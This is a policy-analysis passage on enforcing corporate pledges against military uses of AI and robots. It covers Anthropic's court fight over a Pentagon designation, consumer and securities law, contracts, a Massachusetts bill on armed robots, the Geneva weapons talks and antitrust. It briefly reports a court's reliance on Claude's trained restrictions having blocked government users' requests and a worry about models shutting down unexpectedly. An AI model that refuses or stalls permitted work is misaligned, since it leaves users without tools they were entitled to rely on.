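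The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the interests of "a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges thought AI's unpredictability might be reason enough for Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25.

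Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relied on Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude to follow general principles and not do certain tasks. These restrictions had blocked requests by government users more than once. The two sides had also recently disagreed over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, so the department could not be sure that the model would work when needed. On free speech, Katsas found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

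The wording of the two laws explains some of the disagreement between the courts. The law Lin applied concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The law the D.C. Circuit applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. A company that openly restricts its own product fits the second definition more easily, although neither law seems to have been written with such a company in mind. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

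The courts also interpreted the same events differently. Katsas treated the disagreement over the foreign operation as a sign that Claude might fail. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation for reasons the record doesn't show, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. She also noted that the Pentagon tests every new version of Claude before using it.

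Their disagreement over motive matters most for pledges. If Lin is right, Anthropic was punished for taking its stand in public, and a company could have kept the same limits more safely by keeping quiet about them, though limits that nobody outside knows about aren't a pledge. If Katsas is right, the limits themselves were enough to bring the punishment, and a company that wants similar ones is at risk however discreetly it negotiates. Katsas's reading is worse for the company because it also makes the punishment lawful.

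Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what counts as a supply-chain risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says that contractors now face more uncertainty. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would rehear the case because it had overturned decisions favoring the president's side in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision on the petition.

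Until it does, Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts but can sell to other agencies. Defense contractors may use Claude, though not in their Pentagon work, the same split MeriTalk described in April.

### Who decides on lawful uses

Supporters of the designation argue that a company should not decide how a democracy fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said authority belongs to "the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company". Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations.

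Whoever is right about autonomous weapons, an army also has a practical need to know that its tools will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer would understandably refuse to depend on such a call in the middle of an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty. Reuters quoted Katsas as worrying about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

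Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it defended the weapons limit by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for that use. A developer may well know its model's reliability better than its customer does. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two limits.

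Critics also doubt that the law alone is an adequate limit, with surveillance the clearest example. Legal experts told Nolan that the government may buy Americans' data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. Until Congress closes this gap, "any lawful use" includes uses that many lawmakers might not accept.

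The practical argument works better against a hidden or unpredictable limit than against one written into a contract. The Pentagon knew what Anthropic had ruled out and could have given that work to another model. Unpredictable refusals are a problem, but the government conceded that every large AI model has them, so they can't be a reason to single out Anthropic. The argument about democracy is stronger, and I think it justifies the Pentagon in refusing to buy a product with conditions attached. It doesn't obviously justify telling contractors to stop buying the same product for their own offices.

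Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and civil liberties groups. Employees of OpenAI and Google, who could not stop their own companies from taking the contracts, also filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, which had refused them. In a similar brief to Judge Lin, 38 people who work on AI warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the risks.

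### What held and what gave way

The table compares the three companies. Google appears twice, because its staff succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2026.

| | Google, 2018 | Google, 2025–2026 | OpenAI, 2024–2026 | Anthropic, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the limit stood | Nowhere until the protest | Web page | Web page, later a contract | Contract |
| Money at stake | The Maven contract | Up to $200 million, plus later classified work | Up to $200 million, plus later classified work | Up to $200 million, then billions in other business |
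| Rivals ready to step in | Palantir | OpenAI, xAI and others | Google, xAI and others | OpenAI, Google, xAI and others |
| Pressure from staff | Thousands signed, several resigned | About a thousand signed | Open dissent, at least one senior resignation | Management itself led the refusal |
| Result | Left Maven and wrote a ban | Deleted the ban and accepted any lawful use | Dropped its military ban, then tightened surveillance terms | Gave up most restrictions, kept two and lost the customer |

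Contract size doesn't explain why Anthropic behaved differently, since all the companies had the same contract ceiling in July 2025. If anything, Anthropic had the most to lose after Hegseth's threat.

Rivals could have replaced each of the companies too, but their presence helps to explain how the Pentagon could be so harsh. Hegseth could tell Amodei that other vendors had raised no objection. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, do without the best American models or try to compel four companies at once. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies can forestall a law more often when they act together, and the same reasoning applies when they resist a buyer. OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it would have helped much more by making them a condition of its own contract.

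Staff pressure worked best in 2018, when Google's employees could object to a single, well-known project. By 2026 they were objecting to a general permission and could not point to a particular use because the work was classified. At OpenAI, the pressure came from customers as well as staff and got results within a week. Google faced no comparable customer revolt, perhaps because its deal came two months later and got less attention.

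Where a company had written its limits seems to have mattered more. Google and OpenAI could rewrite their own web pages when they chose, before any customer had publicly asked them to. Anthropic's limits were in its terms with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them. Amodei had to answer, and the public then learned that there were limits to defend.

A contract isn't enough, though. OpenAI's limits are now in a contract as well, but the one on weapons depends on the Pentagon's own policy. A contract also protects a limit only as long as the customer wants the contract. And Anthropic might have refused to drop its limits wherever they were written down, since it told the Pentagon that doing so would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". With only three companies to compare, nobody can separate the effect of a contract from the effect of company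 leaders' convictions.

Lin and Thayer disagree about almost everything else in the case, but both accept that a company may decline the government's business and that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. If the law allowed the Pentagon to do nothing more than that, refusing would have cost Anthropic about $100 million a year. The full court's decision on the petition will help determine whether the next company that refuses risks losing billions.

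## Turning a promise into a binding rule

Anthropic kept its two limits because its present leaders chose to keep them. Their successors, or a new owner, could choose differently. A promise reliably outlasts the people who made it only if somebody else, such as a customer, a shareholder or a prosecutor, can enforce it.

### What buyers and investors can do now

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its test (FTC, 2016), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they buy or do.

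Suppose a robot maker advertises that it never arms its robots but secretly sells armed ones to an army. The claim misleads any school that chose the maker because of it, so the agency would have a good case. If the maker deletes the promise before selling armed robots, later buyers are not misled. Earlier buyers might complain, but the agency would probably have to show that the promise was already misleading when they relied on it, for instance because managers were planning to drop it. Consumer law is much easier to enforce against a secret breach than against an open withdrawal like Google's in 2025. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend withdrawing a pledge before breaking it.

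Buyers can't sue under the federal ban on deceptive business practices, but many state laws do let them sue. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban, usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It gets an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an order covering its privacy promises.

A company might also argue that an open letter is public debate, not advertising, which would put it beyond the agency's reach. Nike tried a similar argument in California after activist Marc Kasky sued over its public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's highest court ruled against Nike 4–3 in 2002, and the company settled the next year for $1.5 million. The 2022 robot letter looks more like advertising than a purely political statement would, because its signatories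 wrote that they wanted the public to trust their products.

Investors have a harder time enforcing a company's promises. Mark Hurd, the chief executive and chairman of Hewlett-Packard, resigned in 2010 after the company concluded that he had broken its code of conduct. A union pension fund sued on behalf of shareholders, arguing the company had misled them by promoting its high ethical standards. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim in 2017 (Justia, *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co*).

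The court called Hewlett-Packard's statements "transparently aspirational", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Securities Class Action* (2017). An investor who alleges fraud has to identify a false or misleading statement of fact, and one executive's misconduct doesn't prove that a company lied about its aspirations. The law firm Benesch explains that the judges also worried the opposite ruling could turn every breach of an ethics code into securities fraud. Hewlett-Packard didn't have to disclose the misconduct either, because it had never suggested that everyone would follow the code.

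A weapons pledge is more specific than a code of ethics. A company either keeps or breaks a promise like "We will not weaponize", so a court might treat it differently from a general statement about integrity. But the robot makers' other promise, to review customers' intended uses "when possible", is close to the kind of language that the Ninth Circuit excused. An investor would also have to show that revealing the truth caused a loss. News of a secret army contract might well raise a robot maker's share price, leaving shareholders with no loss to sue over.

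### Contracts, charters and votes

An open letter is usually not a contract, because nobody gives the signatories anything in return. A customer can make the same pledge binding by writing it into a purchase contract. A hospital chain that orders fifty robots, for example, could require the maker to promise not to sell armed versions, and to take the robots back for a refund if it does. The promise would still bind the company after a change in management, and normally after a merger. A firm that bought only the designs and the factory would not be bound unless it agreed to take over the contract, much as Akorn agreed to keep Lundbeck's restrictions on a drug used in executions.

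The hospital's power to enforce the promise depends on how much a breach would harm it. American courts enforce an agreed payment for breach only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, and an arms sale on another continent does a hospital little measurable harm. The hospital could still cancel its contract, and that threat would be stronger if many customers had the same clause. The alternative is to give the right of enforcement to an outsider who cares about the promise for its own sake, as the Bangladesh Accord did with its unions. The least reliable partner is a customer that wants the weapon, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

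A company can also write the limit into its charter, the founding document it files with a state. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, lets a charter restrict the business a company may do. If directors ignored a clause against making weapons, a shareholder or the state's attorney general could ask a court to stop them. But shareholders can delete the clause, normally by a majority vote on a proposal from the board. At Boston Dynamics, such a clause would restrain the managers but not Hyundai, which controls the votes.

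Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This status gives directors a defense if shareholders complain that refusing the Pentagon cost billions. It doesn't oblige them to refuse, since a different board could defend a different balance. Only shareholders with a substantial stake, not customers or the public, can sue over the balance.

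A stronger safeguard is a special share that carries a veto. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave a foundation a small stake with the power to block a sale of the company. A robot maker could give an independent body a similar share, with a veto over any change to the company's weapons clause. Investors would probably pay less for such a company, which may be why these shares are rare.

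The case of Ben & Jerry's gives some idea of how well a promise survives a company's sale. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement set up an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept the ice cream on sale there. The independent board sued, a judge declined to block the deal, and the two sides settled. The board's powers gave it standing to challenge the deal, which managers without such an agreement would have lacked, but Unilever still got around its subsidiary's decision.

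Shareholder votes are weaker still. In 2019, Amazon investors proposed that the company stop selling facial recognition software to governments unless its board found that the software would not contribute to rights abuses. About 2 percent of the votes were in favor. Such proposals are usually advisory, so boards can ignore them even when a majority votes in favor. At Alphabet, the two founders hold more than half the votes.

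### The Massachusetts bill

A statute can bind people who never made a pledge, including the hobbyists whose videos prompted the 2022 letter. Massachusetts has gone further than any other American state, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026).

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot or drone fitted with a weapon. A first offense would carry 18 months to five years in custody, and a fourth 10 to 15 years. The bill would separately punish anyone who used a robot, armed or not, to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain a person. Victims could sue for damages or a court order, and those who won would have their legal fees paid by the defendant.

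This would close some of the gaps in the letter. Someone who sees an armed robot today can complain only to the maker, but under the bill they could go to the police. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale bind its own buyers, but the ban on possessing an armed robot would also bind every later owner. Kelly Peterson, a lawyer for Boston Dynamics, testified in favor of an earlier Senate version in July 2025. She cited people who had mounted machine guns on robot dogs or sold robots with flamethrowers, according to Wessling (2025), in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*.

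The exemptions cover most of the potential revenue from armed robots. The ban would not apply to the Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard, or defense companies working within a Defense Department contract. The attorney general could also grant waivers to defense companies for other work, and to anyone for education, entertainment or research on preventing unauthorized weaponization. A state has no power to regulate the federal military, but these exemptions mean the bill would enforce the part of the pledge that signatories have the least financial reason to break. Few robot makers planned to sell armed robots to hobbyists, and a military contract is the most likely reason for a company to abandon its pledge.

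It would still restrict the companies in one respect, since a Massachusetts factory would need a waiver to build an armed robot for a foreign army. That matters for Boston Dynamics because its owner, Hyundai, has a defense business in South Korea, although Hyundai could build the robot there instead.

The bill changed as it moved through the legislature. The first version, filed in 2023, relied on fines of $5,000 to $25,000, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, which backed the bill alongside the industry. The January 2025 version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), included prison terms and listed flamethrowers among its examples of weapons. The text that went to the House floor in May 2026 kept the prison terms but dropped flamethrowers from the list. The list isn't exhaustive, so a flamethrower might still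 count as a weapon, but only if its maker had designed it "to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury", and a seller could argue that it was designed for burning weeds.

The House text also loosens the limits on police. The 2025 version required police to get a warrant before sending any robot onto private property where an officer would need a warrant, but the House text requires this only for robots that carry a weapon or bomb-disabling equipment. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody's life is in danger. The text has no exception for using a robot to kill a person, as Dallas police did in 2016 when they sent in a robot with a bomb to end a standoff with a gunman.

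The House passed the bill 155 to 1 on May 20, 2026. Athol Daily News (2026) reported that the only opponent did not speak against it. The bill went to the Senate's budget committee the next day and was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). The legislature's regular formal sessions ended on July 31. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that new rules allow later formal sessions for bills that a committee of both chambers is negotiating. A bill that the Senate hasn't passed doesn't qualify by itself, but Mintz thought lawmakers might add it to a larger package, such as the economic development bill. Otherwise it could pass only in an informal session, where a single member can block it.

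The bill had apparently not become law by November 30, when Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no American laws protect residents from armed police robots. If the Senate doesn't act by early January 2027, the bill will die, as an earlier version did at the end of 2024.

Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict the police too much. Police forces are potential customers for armed robots, so in state politics they can play a role similar to the Pentagon's with AI companies.

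### Against weapons or against a rival

The signatories of the 2022 letter asked governments for a rule against armed robots. A company that makes such a request may also want a rule that hurts its competitors, and by 2026 Boston Dynamics was asking Congress for help against Chinese robot makers. Its chief legal officer, Jason Fiorillo, testified about the threat from them to a House subcommittee on June 30 (*Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, 2026).

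Fiorillo asked for "targeted restrictions on high-risk technologies from abroad", tax incentives for American robots and more government purchases. He also endorsed H.R. 7334 and its Senate companion, S. 4686, which would set up a national commission on robotics. The commission would recommend policies, which could include restrictions on Chinese products, but the bill itself would not restrict any robots. The toughest rule already in force is the Pentagon's ban on contracts with companies on its 1260H list, which has included Unitree since June.

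The commercial motive is clear in Fiorillo's testimony. He said Spot dominated the market for research robots from 2020 to 2022, before cheaper Chinese machines flooded it. He named five American police and public safety agencies that had recently adopted Chinese robot dogs. His case study of Unitree covered the company's security flaws, its reported ties to the Chinese army and its place on the Pentagon's list. He also described a robot dog with a flamethrower, sold in the United States under another brand, as "obviously a white-labelled Unitree robot".

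Fiorillo cited Chinese robot dogs carrying machine guns in joint exercises in Cambodia as a reason to support American manufacturers. He did not raise them as a possible breach of the pledge that Boston Dynamics and Unitree had both signed. He argued that agile robots "will eventually be useful in the battlefield" and told Congress that American and allied forces already use Boston Dynamics robots against improvised bombs and to guard sites. The 2022 letter permits these uses because the robots are unarmed. But a company that promotes its robots as military assets will find it harder to refuse when the military asks to arm them.

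However, Boston Dynamics spent several years supporting a Massachusetts bill that would apply to its own factory and customers. The bill doesn't distinguish robots by origin, so Unitree would gain as much from it as any other maker of unarmed robots. In June, Fiorillo again asked for "clear prohibitions on misuse" and pointed to the company's support for such laws. The hearing was also about competitiveness, so competitors were a natural topic.

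A trade restriction on Chinese robots can't substitute for a weapons rule, even though reports of armed Chinese robots help make the case for both. The Massachusetts bill would let a resident own a Chinese robot dog with a camera but not an American one with a rifle. A ban on Chinese robots would keep out the robot dog with the camera, but it would still let Ghost Robotics, which never signed the letter, sell armed robots.

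Boston Dynamics probably wants both rules, and mixed motives aren't necessarily a problem. The economist Bruce Yandle argued in 1983 that regulations often last because moral campaigners and businesses that profit from them support the same text. His example was the American ban on Sunday liquor sales, which suited both Baptists and bootleggers. The ACLU and the robot makers form a similar coalition behind the Massachusetts bill. The risk is that a federal law could preempt, or override, state ones. Fiorillo asked for preemption in areas such as safety standards and commercial deployment, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If Congress drew those areas broadly and wrote a weak ban on misuse, the federal law could override a stronger state ban that his own company had supported.

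### Geneva

No state or national law can stop a foreign army from arming robots in its own country. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge was meant to fill that gap until governments agreed on rules, and eight years later they still haven't.

The latest attempt ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, after a week of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, but their proposal failed. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted those negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

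The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The agreement does give the talks a date and a subject. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

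Governments that want a treaty could write one without the opponents. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines was made this way, after talks under the same convention had produced only weak limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind Clearpath if Canada joined and put the rules into its own law, because treaties generally bind companies only through national legislation.

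Such a treaty might not bind the armies that buy the most weapons, and members could leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Like Google, they gave up their pledge once the weapons seemed worth having, but they followed the treaty's procedure, which required them to give reasons and six months' notice.

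A treaty would also cover less than the robot makers' letter, because the Geneva talks don't concern robots whose weapons a person fires by remote control.

### When competitors agree not to sell

If the AI companies had agreed among themselves to insist on Anthropic's two limits, they might have broken the law. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on what they will sell and to whom if the agreement unreasonably restrains trade, and good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not justify the rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

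Enforcing a pledge jointly would be legally riskier than making one. If the robot makers agreed to cut off any distributor that sold to an army, a court might compare them to the fashion designers who agreed in the 1930s not to supply shops that stocked copies of their dresses. The Supreme Court ruled against the designers in 1941. Buyers harmed by the agreement, including the federal government, could sue for three times their losses. The penalties that made other industry codes work would therefore expose a weapons pledge to lawsuits.

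On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Under this theory, customers would pay for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

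Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. The subscribers can cite that request as a sign that he saw a legal risk, but the companies can reply that someone who asks for permission to talk has probably not yet struck a deal. Sam Altman's remark that safety work need not wait for a waiver could mean either that each company should act alone or that they should cooperate anyway. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough to support a claim of conspiracy without facts that suggest an agreement, so public statements alone look like a weak basis for the suit. Private messages between the companies, if there are any, could change that.

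The case concerns a slowdown, but the same reasoning applies to weapons. An AI company may decide on its own not to sell the Pentagon a model for autonomous weapons, even if it knows its rivals have refused. The antitrust risk begins when companies promise one another to refuse. The six robot makers signed a joint letter, but nobody appears to have challenged it. They could argue that they weren't competing to sell armed robots and that the letter helps the market by making people willing to buy unarmed ones.

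Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that companies can't sustain restraint unless their rivals share it, which is the free-riding problem again. Opponents argue that leading firms could use safety as a cover for protecting their position, and that a court would find it hard to tell whether they were. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could clarify, for example, that companies may compare methods for detecting misuse. They would be less likely to approve a joint refusal to supply their own government.

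Competitors may safely lobby for a law together. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for legislation that would hurt truckers, so even a selfish motive doesn't make lobbying illegal. The robot makers therefore face less antitrust risk in asking legislators to ban armed robots than they would in policing one another.

The table compares the devices, starting with a bare pledge.

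| Device | Who can enforce it | Against whom | How easily it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge alone | Nobody directly | Nobody | The company deletes it |
| Consumer law | The FTC; buyers under many state laws | A company that breaks a promise it still advertises | The company withdraws the promise first |
| Securities law | Investors who lost money; federal regulators | A company that misstated facts | Vague wording usually avoids it |
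| Customer contract | The customer, or an outsider with rights under it | The company, and usually its successor after a merger | Both sides agree, or the contract ends |
| Charter clause | Shareholders and the state's attorney general | Directors and managers | Usually a majority vote, unless an independent holder has a veto |
| Shareholder proposal | Usually nobody, since most are advisory | The board, through embarrassment | The board ignores it |
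| Massachusetts bill (not law) | Prosecutors and people harmed | Anyone in the state outside the exemptions | The legislature would have to repeal it, or Congress override it |
| Limits on Chinese robots | Federal agencies | Listed companies and their suppliers | The Pentagon can remove a company from its list; Congress can change the law |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons (none yet) | Other member governments; national courts where it becomes law | Member governments, and companies through national law | A member withdraws after giving notice |
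| Joint agreement among competitors | The members, at the risk of an antitrust suit | The members | Any member leaves, or a court strikes it down |
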